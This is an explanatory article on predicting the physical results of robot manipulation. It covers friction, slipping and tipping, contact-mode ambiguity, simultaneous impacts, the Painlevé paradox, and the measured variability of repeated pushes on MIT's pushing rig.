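# Predicting the Physical Outcome of a Robot's Actions

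## What has to be predicted before a robot acts

Robotic manipulation deals with machines that move and alter objects by touch. *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) defines it as an agent's control of its environment through selective contact. In a factory, engineers can work out a robot's motions in advance because they control which objects are in front of it and where they are. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, they usually cannot. The robot's software has to choose motions among objects that nobody has measured, and it has to predict what each motion will do to those objects and to the people nearby. A safety check uses such a prediction to accept, reject or stop a plan.

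Watching the robot and stopping it when something goes wrong is only a partial substitute for prediction. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) point out in *ContactGuard* that failures often become apparent only after the robot has committed to contact. By then, a poor approach may already have knocked the object aside. Their monitor predicts the result of a touch before it happens.

### A box, a crowded table and a shelf

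Suppose a robot arm has to move a wooden box from a table to a shelf. The box is 30 cm tall and 10 cm deep, and weighs 1 kg. A glass jar and other objects stand too close to the box for the gripper to fit around it. The arm must first push the box along the table into a gap, then pick it up, carry it to the shelf and set it down. A person is working next to the shelf.

The *state* of this scene is the positions, velocities and physical properties of the robot and the objects at one moment. *Introduction to Manipulation Notes*, a set of teaching notes, describes state as everything one needs to know about a system to predict how it will evolve. A single rigid body in open space takes at least twelve numbers, six for its position and orientation and six for how fast those are changing. The jar takes another twelve. A prediction also needs mass, shape and friction. *A Review of Robot Learning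 for Manipulation* (Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris, 2019) puts these in a separate "context" because they stay fixed during a task.

An *action* is a command to the robot, and a *plan* is the series of actions that the software is set to carry out. Planners often work with larger units called *skills*. A skill is a reusable piece of behaviour lasting seconds, such as push, pick or place, with parameters for where and how. Kroemer and colleagues describe a skill by the states from which it may start, the probability that it stops on reaching a given state, and the controller that turns states into motor commands while it runs. A skill's *precondition* is what must be true before it starts, and its *effect* is what it should make true. A *typed skill* has both written down, along with the permitted kinds and ranges of its parameters.

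A *forward model* takes a state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state *s′*, either as a single answer or as a probability distribution, which Kroemer and colleagues write as T(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The model can be a set of equations, a physics simulator or a trained network. To predict the outcome of a whole plan, the software uses each predicted state as the starting state for the next action, so an error in predicting the push carries into the prediction for the pick.

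For the box, a safety check would need roughly the following.

| Step | Information the check needs | Outcomes it has to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reach towards the box | The arm's shape and joint limits; the positions of the obstacles and the person | The arm hits the jar |
| Push | Height and direction of the push; friction under the box and at the fingertip; where the weight sits inside; what stands in the way | The box topples, or turns and shoves the jar off the table |
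| Pick up | The box's position to within the gripper's clearance; its weight, strength and surface | The box twists in the grip, slips out or cracks |
| Carry | The shape of arm and box together; how firmly the grip holds; how the person may move | The box strikes the person or falls |
| Place | The shelf's height and depth; the tilt of the box in the gripper; what already stands there | The box lands on its edge and drops towards the person |

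Current checks predict some of these outcomes. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a geometric filter between a robot and its vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The filter uses a depth camera to map the obstacles in three dimensions, and it predicts the path of the gripper and anything it carries over the next few commands. It releases only the commands before the first step at which it predicts a moving part will get too close to an obstacle. If the first command fails, the arm backs away. The filter cut the share of runs that broke a safety constraint from 52.6% to 6.1% without using friction coefficients or masses. It doesn't need them because it exempts the contacts that the task requires, such as the gripper touching its target or the target touching its support. On the crowded table, the filter could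 stop the arm from hitting the jar, but it would not predict whether the box slides or falls over when the arm pushes it.

### Motion through free space

The reach is the easiest case in the table. Mason describes "programmed motion", the basic ability of an industrial robot, as giving any load bolted to the arm a specified motion, with a stated accuracy and within stated limits on speed, acceleration and weight. Some fast factory arms return to the same point to within 0.1 mm. To check a path, the software treats each set of joint angles as one point in a *configuration space* and counts a point as free if the arm overlaps no obstacle there. A safe path is a curve that stays within the free points. Planning programs commonly generate candidate curves and test them for collisions as they go.

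Geometry and joint limits therefore determine most of the outcome, but not all of it. An arm lags behind its commands, so Wang and colleagues predict the gripper's path from its recent motion as well as from the commands. The prediction also depends on the obstacles being where the software places them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in learned forward models, gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it.

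### Contact and friction

The box has no motors, unlike the arm, so it moves only through contact forces, such as those the fingertip applies when it touches the box. Kroemer and colleagues describe manipulation as a system with several *modes*. Motion changes smoothly within a mode, and the system jumps to another mode when a contact forms or breaks. Because of these jumps, a small difference in the state can greatly change the result.

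Mason's example is a robot writing on a blackboard. If the board is slightly closer than expected, the chalk breaks, and if it is slightly farther away, the chalk doesn't touch it. Friction can also jam a block at an angle when a robot squeezes it between two flat fingers, even though the squeeze should line the block up squarely.

The simplest useful account of friction is Coulomb's law. Where two surfaces touch, the *normal force* presses them together at right angles to the surface, and the *tangential force* acts along it. The law puts a ceiling on the second in terms of the first:

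|tangential force| ≤ μ × normal force

The coefficient μ depends on the pair of materials. *Statics Reference*, a course page, gives typical values of 0.5 for wood on wood, 0.6 for steel on steel and 0.1 for shoes on ice. The box weighs about 9.8 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, friction with the table can resist a sideways push of up to 4.9 newtons.

If the arm pushes low on the box with 3 newtons, friction opposes it with an equal force and the box stays put, so the contact is *sticking*. At 6 newtons, friction reaches its maximum of 4.9 newtons, the remaining 1.1 newtons accelerate the box, and the contact is *sliding*. When the gripper later lifts the box, the normal force from the table drops to zero, and so does the friction. The contact is then *separating*, because a dry surface cannot pull the box back. The *contact mode* specifies which surfaces touch and whether each contact is sticking,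 sliding or separating.

A push involves at least two frictional contacts at once, one between the finger and the box and one between the box and the table. Real friction also varies, so a single μ describes it only approximately. *Realtime State Estimation with Tactile and Visual sensing* (2017) cites a large set of recorded pushes in which friction changed with the place on the surface and the direction of sliding.

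Coulomb's law is already enough to show how a small error turns one result into another. Engineering Statics' *Slipping vs. Tipping* gives the method: work out the force that would make the box slide, then the force that would make it tip, and see which is smaller. The box slides when the push exceeds μ times its weight. It starts to tip over its far bottom edge when the push times its height above the table exceeds the weight times the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to that edge. Setting the two forces equal gives a critical height:

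critical height = (distance from centre of mass to far edge) / μ

With the weight in the middle of the box, the distance is 5 cm, and with μ at 0.5 the critical height is 10 cm. A slow push from a smooth fingertip below that height slides the box, and a higher push tips it. Purdue University's *Tipping vs. slipping* shows the same effect of push height with simulated blocks that have identical friction. The total weight cancels out, so weighing the box would not help. If μ is 0.6 instead, the critical height falls to 8.3 cm. If the contents have shifted 1 cm towards the far edge, it falls to 8 cm. A box that has started to tip may still rock back if the arm stops in time, but it will fall over if the arm keeps pushing.

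### Four sources of uncertainty

Suppose the robot plans to push the box at 9.5 cm. The calculation predicts that the box will slide, with a margin of 5 mm. Four kinds of error can use up that margin, and each has its own remedy.

*Perception error* is a wrong estimate of the current state, which better sensors can reduce. For example, the camera may place the tabletop 6 mm too high, so the fingertip touches the side of the box 6 mm higher than planned. *Execution error* is a difference between the commanded motion and the actual one, such as when the state estimate is right but the arm arrives 6 mm too high. Better motors and controllers reduce this error. Roboticists have treated the two together for decades. In *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, Lozano-Perez, Mason and Taylor (1984) planned assembly motions from explicit estimates of sensing and control error,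 because robot programs were so sensitive to both that engineers had to rewrite them for each task. Donald (1987), in *Error Detection and Recovery for Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty*, added error in the model of the surroundings, which he said had received little attention.

Donald was writing about geometry, but the same idea extends to friction, mass and the equations themselves. *Model ignorance* is uncertainty that comes from not knowing these things, and more data can reduce it. Kroemer and colleagues call this *epistemic* uncertainty and give the example of a closed container lowered into water. Its mass and volume determine whether it floats, so a robot that does not know the mass cannot predict whether it will float.

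When an object slides slowly, its mass and its friction with the table affect the motion in much the same way, so a robot cannot tell them apart by watching the object move. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) therefore keeps a probability distribution over the possible values instead of settling on one pair. Relying on a single estimate is risky in open-loop execution, where the robot makes no corrections from its sensors. According to *Robust Pushing* (2024), open-loop plans are likely to fail if they assume an accurate model.

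*Process variability* is the spread in outcomes that remains when someone repeats an action as exactly as the equipment allows. In *A Plan and Its Execution*, LaValle (2020) gives this variability as a reason to distinguish a plan from its execution, because the same plan run many times from the same starting state leads to different future states. Kroemer and colleagues call this *aleatoric* uncertainty and give the example of a door that opens on 98% of attempts.

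Whether uncertainty counts as variability or ignorance can depend on the model. Standard models of pushing treat friction as deterministic, but the results of real pushes vary. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) traces most of that variation to simple mechanical causes, so some of what looks like chance is physics that the model left out. A check that uses the simpler model still has to include the variation in its prediction. Better measurement can't remove all uncertainty, because the rigid-body laws can allow several results from a single impact even when every quantity is known.

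### Why the likeliest outcome is not enough

Suppose the push at 9.5 cm slides the box 98 times in 100 and topples it twice. A model that returns only the most likely outcome predicts a slide every time and is right 98% of the time. A check that relies on this model will pass every push. If the robot makes 50 such pushes in a day, all independent, the chance of at least one toppled box is about 64%. Returning the average outcome is no better, because the average of 98 upright boxes and two lying flat is a box leaning at about two degrees, which never occurs.

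The check therefore needs a separate probability for the bad outcome, which has to be weighed against the harm it would cause. A 2% chance of toppling may be tolerable for an empty box on a bare table, but not beside a glass jar, and still less above someone's hands. There are also more possible harms when a person is close. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists object motion, grasp stability and contact with the surroundings among the risks of handling objects. Around people, it adds injury, the uncertainty of human behaviour, and whether people feel safe.

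Planning makes the problem worse. A planner may compare hundreds of candidate pushes and keep the one with the best predicted result. It therefore tends to pick pushes whose predictions are too favourable, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe for learned models. A model that is accurate on randomly chosen pushes can thus be less accurate on the pushes the robot actually makes. The survey also warns that models trained to predict only what a task requires may drop alternative outcomes altogether. For example, a model trained to predict whether the box reaches the gap may not track what happens to the jar.

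An estimate of the spread also helps the robot choose a better action. Kroemer and colleagues mention a robot that walks over to a bin and drops an object in, because throwing it would give a wider range of results. The robot can make a similar choice with the box by pushing at 4 cm instead of 9.5 cm. The box would then tip only if μ exceeded 1.25, and *Statics Reference* lists only 1.0 even for rubber on dry concrete. Errors of a few millimetres no longer matter. A raised joint in the tabletop could still catch the leading edge and trip the box, which the friction coefficient does not account for.

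## Why the laws of contact do not fix a single outcome

The calculation for the pushed box gave one answer at each height because it covered a simple case, a slow push on a box at rest on the table, with no impacts. When the sliding box hits the jar, or an object lands on the shelf, the same laws of contact can allow several outcomes, and in some configurations they allow none. Even where they allow only one, that outcome may depend on details that no robot can measure.

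### The rules for rigid bodies

Most planning and simulation software treats objects as *rigid bodies*, which never bend or dent. Halm (2023), in *Addressing Stiffness-Induced Challenges in Modeling and Identification for Rigid-Body Systems*, sets out the usual rules for contact between them. The *complementarity condition* links the gap φ between two surfaces to the normal force λ that pushes them apart:

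φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φ × λ = 0

The gap cannot be negative, because solid objects do not overlap. The force cannot be negative either, because dry surfaces push but do not pull. Their product is zero because surfaces exert no force across a gap, which is why the table stops pushing on the box once the gripper lifts it. When the gap is zero, the condition allows any force from zero upwards, and the remaining equations have to determine which one applies.

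Coulomb's law limits friction to μ times the normal force. In three dimensions, the contact forces that satisfy this limit form a *friction cone* around the line perpendicular to the surface. When μ is 0.5, the cone extends about 27 degrees from that line in every direction. When a contact slides, friction is at its limit and opposes the motion. A sticking contact can exert any force inside the cone.

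This freedom causes trouble even for an object that stays still. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts*, a 2016 analysis, notes that the contact forces are indeterminate when both contacts stick. Similarly, a rigid box that just fits between two fixed walls may press on both with 1 newton or with 100, and the equations balance either way. The box doesn't move in either case, but checking whether it will crush something requires knowing the force.

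An impact needs one more rule. Rigid bodies cannot slow down gradually by denting, so their velocities have to jump:

M(v⁺ − v⁻) = JᵀΛ

Here v⁻ and v⁺ are the velocities just before and after the impact. M contains the masses and moments of inertia, Λ contains the *impulses* (force multiplied by time) at the contacts, and Jᵀ converts those impulses into changes in the bodies' motion. For a 1 kg box that hits a wall squarely at 0.5 m/s and stops, the impulse is 0.5 newton-seconds. Calculating the impulse requires a law about friction and bounce in addition to this equation, and Halm notes that no single law is accepted for several simultaneous impacts.

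### How contact modes multiply

In a two-dimensional side view, each contact has four possible modes: separating, sticking, sliding one way or sliding the other. *Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts* (2022) states that *c* contacts have 4ᶜ combinations of modes. In this view, the pushed box touches the table at two corners and the fingertip at one point, which gives 64 combinations. If it also touches the jar, there are 256.

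Rigidity rules out most combinations of sticking and slipping at an object's contacts. The two bottom corners of a box, for example, cannot slide in opposite directions along a flat table. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) counts three options for each contact of a gripped object in two dimensions: stick, slip one way or slip the other. Ten contacts therefore have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, but the paper shows that the number consistent with rigid motion grows only with the square of the number of contacts. In three dimensions, *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) reports that a single object usually has between 50 and 400 possible combinations, or modes, few enough for a planner to list. The number of modes multiplies across objects that move independently, so two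 objects with 100 modes each have 10,000 between them.

To find out which mode will occur, the software can try them in turn. It assumes a mode, which turns the inequalities into equations, and solves for the forces and accelerations. It then checks the solution and rejects the mode if a check fails, for example if the box was assumed to stick to the table but would need more friction than μ allows. A mode that passes every check is called *consistent*.

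Ideally, exactly one mode is consistent, but an object at rest may have one consistent mode in which it stays put and another in which it starts to move. *Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts* calls such a state ambiguous and says that rigid models generally cannot resolve the ambiguity.

### Two impacts at once

Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, give the example of a phone that drops upright onto the floor, so that both corners of its lower edge land together. The phone is 7.4 cm wide and 16.1 cm tall, and weighs 190 g. It lands at 14 cm/s, the speed it would reach in a fall of one millimetre. A corner sticks where it lands, and the impacts are *inelastic*, meaning that the corners do not bounce. Three results are plausible:

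- Both corners receive equal impulses at the same moment, and the phone stops dead.
- The left corner strikes first and sticks. The phone starts to turn about it, which drives the right corner into the floor. The phone then pivots about the right corner, and the left one lifts off.
- The right corner strikes first, and the mirror image follows.

At this speed the difference is tiny, because a phone that pivots will rock by only about a tenth of a degree. But for a phone of these dimensions and uniform density, the same rules imply that a 12 cm drop would topple it if the corners struck one after the other and leave it standing if they struck together.

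Their second example is closer to pushing. A box with 1 m sides, tilted by 10 degrees, slides along the floor on one corner and hits a wall at 1 m/s. The blow from the wall drives the lower corner into the floor, which causes a second impact. If a standard method calculates both impacts together and there is enough friction, the box comes to rest. If the wall impact finishes before the floor impact begins, both impacts turn the box in the same direction. The corner at the wall then lifts away, and the corner on the floor keeps sliding.

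Two separate impacts rarely happen at the same instant, but Halm and Posa point out that one impact is enough to cause the problem when the bodies are already in contact elsewhere. This happens whenever the box on the crowded table slides into the jar, because the box is already touching the table and the fingertip.

When objects collide at several contacts at once without losing energy, the conservation laws provide too few equations to determine a unique outcome. In *A propagative model of simultaneous impact*, Seghete and Murphey (2014) start with a single contact, where conservation of momentum and energy determines the one unknown impulse. A second contact adds an unknown but no equation, so a continuous range of outcomes satisfies the laws. Their method treats the objects as if tiny gaps separated them and works out one collision at a time. This reduces the range to a finite number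 of outcomes, but there can still be more than one, depending on which collision comes first.

For impacts with no bounce, Seghete and Murphey's equations give a single answer because they require every contact to stay closed afterwards. Halm and Posa allow a contact to open again, so the phone has three possible results. The single answer therefore depends on an assumption that a real phone may not satisfy.

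Engineers can sometimes avoid this ambiguity by design. Seghete and Murphey derived conditions under which the order of elastic impacts does not affect the outcome, and used them to choose the proportions and gait of a simulated legged robot. This approach is harder to apply to a robot working in someone's kitchen, because it cannot choose the shapes of the objects it handles.

### A model that returns a set of outcomes

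Halm and Posa propose a *set-valued* model, which is meant to return every physically reasonable result of an impact. It extends a method that Routh published in 1891 for a single contact. Routh's method builds up the normal impulse in small steps. At each step it adds the friction that opposes the current sliding and updates the velocity. It stops when the surfaces are no longer approaching each other.

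With several contacts, Halm and Posa let each step divide the impulse among them in any proportion, and the proportion can change from step to step. Giving everything to the left corner of the phone until it stops, and then everything to the right, produces one of the pivoting results. An equal split brings the phone to rest, and other splits give slower pivots in between. In mathematical form, the model is a *differential inclusion*:

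dv/ds ∈ D(v)

The variable *s* measures how much impulse the contacts have delivered so far, and D(v) is the set of possible velocity changes at velocity v. An ordinary differential equation would allow only one change at each velocity.

Halm and Posa prove that even this permissive model has at least one solution from every configuration in which bodies touch. They also prove that every solution ends the impact before the total impulse exceeds a limit proportional to the speed beforehand. The second proof relies on the contacts removing kinetic energy throughout the impact. They cannot keep removing it at an ever slower rate without the impact ending.

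*Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (2019), by the same two authors, contains an earlier termination proof, which they believed was the first for set-valued results of simultaneous frictional impacts. The 2021 paper simplifies the analysis and extends the model to the motion before and after the impact. For that longer motion, the existence of a solution also requires that motors and gravity add energy only at a limited rate, which holds for many robots.

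The termination result also requires that no set of contact forces can press on the object and cancel out completely. This excludes an object jammed between immovable surfaces, such as the box between two fixed walls. The model also leaves out bouncing.

Computing the full set of outcomes is harder than proving that it exists. Halm and Posa approximate it by simulating the impact many times with random divisions of the impulse. They used 16,384 runs for the phone and more than a million for three disks that form a small tower as the top one lands. A standard method predicts that the tower comes to rest, but in their runs it also fell apart in several ways. They could not be sure that they had found every outcome. Their theory shows that enough runs will approximate the whole set if each small step has a unique answer, but no one yet has a method for calculating how many are enough.

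A safety check could still use such a set of outcomes. If the set is complete and every outcome in it is harmless, the check can accept the plan without knowing which corner lands first. If one outcome sends the box into the jar, the check cannot determine how likely that is, because the set contains no probabilities. The bad outcome might happen half the time or never, since the model can include results that do not occur in practice. A check that rejects every plan with a bad outcome will also reject some safe plans.

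### The Painlevé paradox

The phone has too many predicted outcomes. A rod sliding along a rough floor can have none. The French mathematician Paul Painlevé, who later became prime minister, described this problem in a series of papers from 1895. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, work through his best-known example, a rod that falls over while its lower tip slides along the floor. They write the tip's acceleration away from the floor as

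acceleration = b + p × λ

where *b* is the acceleration the tip would have with no contact force, and *p* is the amount that each newton of normal force adds.

Normally *p* is positive, because the floor pushes the tip upwards. But the normal force also creates friction, and friction turns the rod. If friction is strong enough, then at some angles this turning drives the tip down faster than the normal force lifts it, and *p* becomes negative. There are four combinations:

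| | *p* positive | *p* negative |
|---|---|---|
| *b* negative (the tip would move into the floor) | The tip stays on the floor, with force −b/p | No valid motion |
| *b* positive (the tip would leave the floor) | The tip lifts off | The tip may lift off or stay on the floor |

The top-right case is *inconsistent*. The tip cannot stay on the floor, because any upward force from the floor would push it further in, and it cannot leave, because without that force it accelerates downwards. The bottom-right case is *indeterminate*, because the equations allow the tip either to stay or to leave.

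For a uniform rod, *p* can be negative only if μ exceeds 4/3, and this first happens at an angle of about 63 degrees from the horizontal. A rod that starts out sliding normally can reach the paradox only if μ is above roughly 1.54. Both values are well above the coefficient for rubber on dry concrete. But Champneys and Várkonyi argue that the paradox is more than a curiosity. The threshold for a rod falls as more of its mass sits near the centre, and other mechanisms can have much lower thresholds.

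The paradox also has visible effects. A piece of chalk pushed across a blackboard with its tip pointing ahead can skip and leave a dotted line, as it repeatedly sticks, lifts off and strikes the board again. Robot arms judder in a similar way when they push along a rough surface. A planner that predicts a smooth slide for a stiff fingertip may therefore be wrong about the kind of motion as well as its speed.

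One remedy is to allow a sudden impulse at a contact that was not about to collide, and another is to make the contact slightly springy. For a single point of contact in two dimensions, Champneys and Várkonyi show that these additions resolve the paradox except in special cases. These include *dynamic jam*, where *b* and *p* reach zero together, and *reverse chatter*, where a series of impacts grows from nothing, like a film of a bouncing ball played backwards.

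With two contacts, whether a sudden impulse of this kind is possible can depend on the stiffness and damping of the contacts, according to *Transitions and singularities during slip motion of rigid bodies* (2017). A rigid model includes neither. Champneys and Várkonyi say that almost nothing is known about contact along a line or over an area, which is how most household objects rest on a table.

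### Ambiguous models and sensitive objects

Champneys and Várkonyi describe the paradox as a failure of rigid-body theory, not a puzzle about the real world. A real phone does not have three possible outcomes. It lands with one corner slightly lower than the other, and both corners deform a little, and these details determine what it does next.

These details are very small. If the phone tilts by a hundredth of a degree, one corner is 13 micrometres lower than the other. At a falling speed of 14 cm/s, the lower corner lands about 90 microseconds earlier. A camera taking 1,000 pictures a second would usually show both corners in the air in one picture and both on the floor in the next.

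The two problems have different remedies. If the model permits several answers, it needs more physics, such as the stiffness of the corners, because more precise inputs will not select one. If the model gives one answer that depends on a tiny detail, a better measurement would help, but the robot may have no way to make it. The two problems often occur together. Halm and Posa (2019) say that where the rigid model gives several answers, the real system is often extremely sensitive to its starting state.

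An ambiguous prediction is therefore a useful warning, but much robotics software loses it because simulators usually use a fixed rule to select one outcome. Halm and Posa warn that a robot that learns or plans a motion in such a simulator may rely on an outcome that is unstable in reality. Repeating the simulation with the same inputs will not reveal the problem if the rule selects the same outcome every time.

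### How small errors grow through collisions

Sensitivity can also build up over a series of collisions that each have a unique outcome. For example, a robot might face a row of smooth balls about the size of pool balls (radius R = 2.85 cm), with neighbouring centres d = 30 cm apart. The robot sends the first ball towards the second, and each ball should knock the next one straight along the row.

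Suppose the first ball sets off at a small angle α from the row. By the time it reaches the second ball, its path is off-centre by about d × α, with α in radians. The two centres are 2R apart at the moment of contact, so the line between them makes an angle of about dα/2R with the path. A smooth ball leaves along that line. Measured from the row, its error is on the opposite side and has the size

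new error = (d/2R − 1) × α

With these numbers, each collision multiplies the error by 4.3. An error of 0.1 degrees becomes 0.43 degrees after one collision, 1.8 degrees after two and about 8 degrees after three. The fourth collision sends the next ball almost 40 degrees off course, and it misses its target. To keep the error to 8 degrees after ten collisions, the robot would have to aim the first ball to within about four millionths of a degree.

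The growth of the aiming error depends on the spacing between the balls. If their centres are less than 11.4 cm apart, the factor is below one and the error shrinks. A chain of collisions is therefore sometimes predictable, but a model needs accurate geometry to predict whether the error will grow or shrink. In the opening shot of a pool game, the racked balls touch each other, so the order of impacts also matters.

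### The pressure under a pushed object

Slow pushing avoids impacts, but how the object slides and turns still depends on how its weight is spread across its base, because the friction on each part depends on the weight that part carries. Neither a camera image nor the object's total weight reveals this distribution. Slight unevenness in the table or the base can shift the load from the middle to the edges.

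A thin bar shows how much this matters. The bar is 20 cm long and lies across the robot's path. Its centre of mass is in the middle, and the fingertip pushes it slowly forward at a point 5 cm to the right of the middle. The bar starts to turn about whichever point makes the frictional loss smallest for that movement of the fingertip. The answer depends on where the weight rests:

| Where the bar presses on the table | Distance from fingertip to turning point | Initial rotation per centimetre of push |
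|---|---|---|
| Only at the middle | 5 cm | 11.5° |
| Evenly along its length | 11.2 cm | 5.1° |
| Half at each end | 15 cm | 3.8° |

The bar has the same shape, weight, friction coefficient and centre of mass in all three cases, but its rate of rotation varies by a factor of three. A model that assumes even pressure will predict 5.1 degrees every time. Repeated pushes on one bar might reveal its actual rate, but unevenness elsewhere on the table could change it. Experiments are needed to measure how much real pushes vary.

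The direction of rotation is easier to predict. In *Mechanics and Planning of Manipulator Pushing Operations* (1986), Mason proved a rule for it that does not require the pressure at each point. The rule uses the *centre of friction*, the balance point of the friction forces when the object slides without turning. If μ is the same everywhere and the push is close to table level, this point lies directly below the centre of mass.

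The rule uses three lines through the point where the finger touches the object. Two are the edges of the finger's friction cone, and the third is the direction in which the finger moves. Seen from behind the finger, the object turns anticlockwise if at least two of the lines pass to the right of the centre of friction, and clockwise if at least two pass to the left.

Suppose the finger pushes the 10 cm deep box straight ahead, near its base and 1 cm to the right of the middle. The centre of friction is 5 cm in front of the finger. With μ = 0.5 at the fingertip, one edge of the friction cone passes 1.5 cm to the left of the centre of friction, the other edge passes 3.5 cm to the right, and the line of motion passes 1 cm to the right. Two of the three lines pass to the right, so the box turns anticlockwise. This result holds for slow pushes that obey Coulomb's law, whatever the pressure pattern,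 provided the robot's estimate of the centre of friction is correct.

In *The Motion of a Pushed, Sliding Workpiece* (1988), Peshkin and Sanderson bounded the rate of rotation by working out where the turning point could lie for every possible pressure pattern under the object. In the simple case of the bar, the turning point cannot lie beyond the far end as long as the bar's weight balances about its middle, so the bar always starts turning at a rate of at least 3.8 degrees per centimetre.

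Peshkin and Sanderson used the slowest possible rotation to calculate how far a flat finger must push a part with straight sides to guarantee that one side ends up flush against the finger. The robot may push further than it needs to, but it does not have to know the pressure. The same bound would not help a plan that needs the part to stop at exactly 20 degrees, because the part could reach that angle earlier or later than expected.

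### The cost of computing an answer

Even when the rules define the possible outcomes, working them out can take too long. Simulators often write the contact rules as a *linear complementarity problem*, which means finding numbers that satisfy many conditions of the form φ × λ = 0 at once. Solving such problems for frictional contact is *NP-hard*, according to a 1991 paper by Baraff that Halm cites. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Some methods find an answer in a finite number of steps under suitable conditions, but that number can be very large in the worst case.

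Planning with uncertainty can be harder still. John Canny and John Reif studied a version of it in *New Lower Bound Techniques for Robot Motion Planning Problems* (1987). Their robot is a point in three dimensions that starts somewhere inside a given region. It receives commands to move in a straight line, but its actual motion may differ from the command, and it may slide along obstacles. The problem is to find a sequence of commanded velocities guaranteed to bring it to the goal.

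Canny and Reif proved that this planning problem is hard for *nondeterministic exponential time*, which means it is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It follows that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hardness would support that conclusion only if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved.

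Canny and Reif's result concerns the worst case, in which someone can arrange the obstacles to make planning difficult. It does not show that pushing one box across an open table is hard to plan. It also covers only uncertainty about where the robot goes among obstacles that never move, so it leaves out objects the robot can move, such as a box that might topple or knock over a jar.

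## How much the outcome of the same push varies

Uneven pressure is one reason two pushes that look identical can end differently. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) measured this variation by having a robot at MIT repeat one push thousands of times. Much of the later research on variation in pushing uses their recordings.

### The MIT pushing rig

In the rig, an industrial arm uses a stiff, upright steel rod to push a flat steel object across a horizontal plate. A sensor at the wrist measures force, and five cameras track reflective markers on the object. The system takes readings 250 times a second. It locates the rod to 0.1 mm, and the object to within 0.5 mm and 0.5 degrees.

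Yu and colleagues varied six things:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | 11 flat shapes, including rectangles, triangles and ellipses, weighing about 0.8 to 1.3 kg |
| Surface | ABS and Delrin (both hard plastics), plywood, and rubbery polyurethane |
| Contact point | 33 to 44 points around the object's edge |
| Direction | Nine angles, up to 80 degrees either side of straight on |
| Speed | 10 to 500 mm/s |
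| Acceleration | 0 to 2.5 m/s² |

Each push followed a fixed straight line of 5 cm, with no corrections. The robot made about 6,000 pushes for each pairing of object and surface. When an object moved too far away, the robot dragged it back to roughly the middle of the plate and continued without human help.

The group also tested the assumption that a single friction coefficient, μ, describes a pair of materials. They trapped a steel block in a loose cage, slid it back and forth, and measured the friction. On ABS, μ started at about 0.15 and varied from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.017. Rubbing also polished the surfaces, and after 100 passes μ had fallen by 22% on Delrin and 14% on ABS. Polyurethane barely wore, but its friction was about one and a half times as high in some directions as in others. Its μ also rose to about 1.0 at high speed.

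### Two thousand repeats of one push

For the repeated test, the robot used a rod to push a 9 cm square block at a point halfway between the middle of one side and the corner. The rod moved straight ahead for 15 cm at 20 mm/s, and the block slid and turned. The robot repeated this push 2,000 times on each surface. The last column below compares the average result with the prediction of a standard analytical model, which assumes slow motion, even pressure and uniform friction.

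| Surface | Average rotation | Standard deviation of rotation | Standard deviation of final position | Model's error in the average final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 74.7° | 3.2° | 5.5 mm | 31 mm |
| Delrin | 78.5° | 1.3° | 3.4 mm | 47 mm |
| Plywood | 70.2° | 4.2° | 8.1 mm | 6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 69.3° | 4.5° | 11.7 mm | 13 mm |

The model makes the same prediction for all four surfaces because, under its assumptions, the coefficient of friction beneath the block does not affect the path of a slow push. The prediction is close on plywood, but on Delrin, where repeated pushes agree best, it misses the average by 14 standard deviations. The model's error on Delrin is therefore a far larger problem than the variation between pushes. A robot that saw only how consistent the pushes were might wrongly conclude that they were easy to predict.

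The final positions on ABS also fell into at least three clusters, so an average and a standard deviation describe them poorly.

### Some pushes are steadier than others

Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, used the same rig to compare how much the outcomes of different pushes vary. In each push, the rod moved 1 cm at 20 mm/s, starting from one of 11 points along a side of the block. At each point they tried 31 directions, from -1.5 to 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees either side of straight on). They repeated each of these 341 pushes 100 times. According to MIT MCube, the laboratory that published the data, all the pushes used the same square block.

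When some pushes were repeated, the block finished in nearly the same place each time. Other pushes sent it to different places, even though the repeats were indistinguishable to the sensors and the arm. For a few pushes, the outcomes fell into separate groups. The standard deviation was between 10% and 40% of the expected motion and could differ by a factor of ten between pushes. Certain contact points and directions tended to be unreliable on every surface, so a planner could learn to avoid them.

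Even 100 repeats of the same push can miss a rare result. An outcome with a 1% chance on each push will not appear in about 37% of sets of 100 pushes.

### Learning the average and the spread

To predict both the average and the spread, Bauza and Rodriguez used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates the result of a new push from the results of similar ones. It predicts a bell curve. For a push *u*, defined by its speed, contact point and angle, the variance of that curve has two parts:

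predicted variance = c²(u) + σ²

The first part, c²(u), is uncertainty about the average outcome due to limited data. It is large where the robot has tried few similar pushes and shrinks as data accumulate. The second part, σ², is the process variability, the spread in outcomes that remains even when the average is well known. An ordinary Gaussian process uses a single value of σ² for every push. Bauza and Rodriguez replaced it with σ²(u), which varies with the push, and trained a second Gaussian process to estimate its logarithm. They built separate models for the two directions of movement and for rotation.

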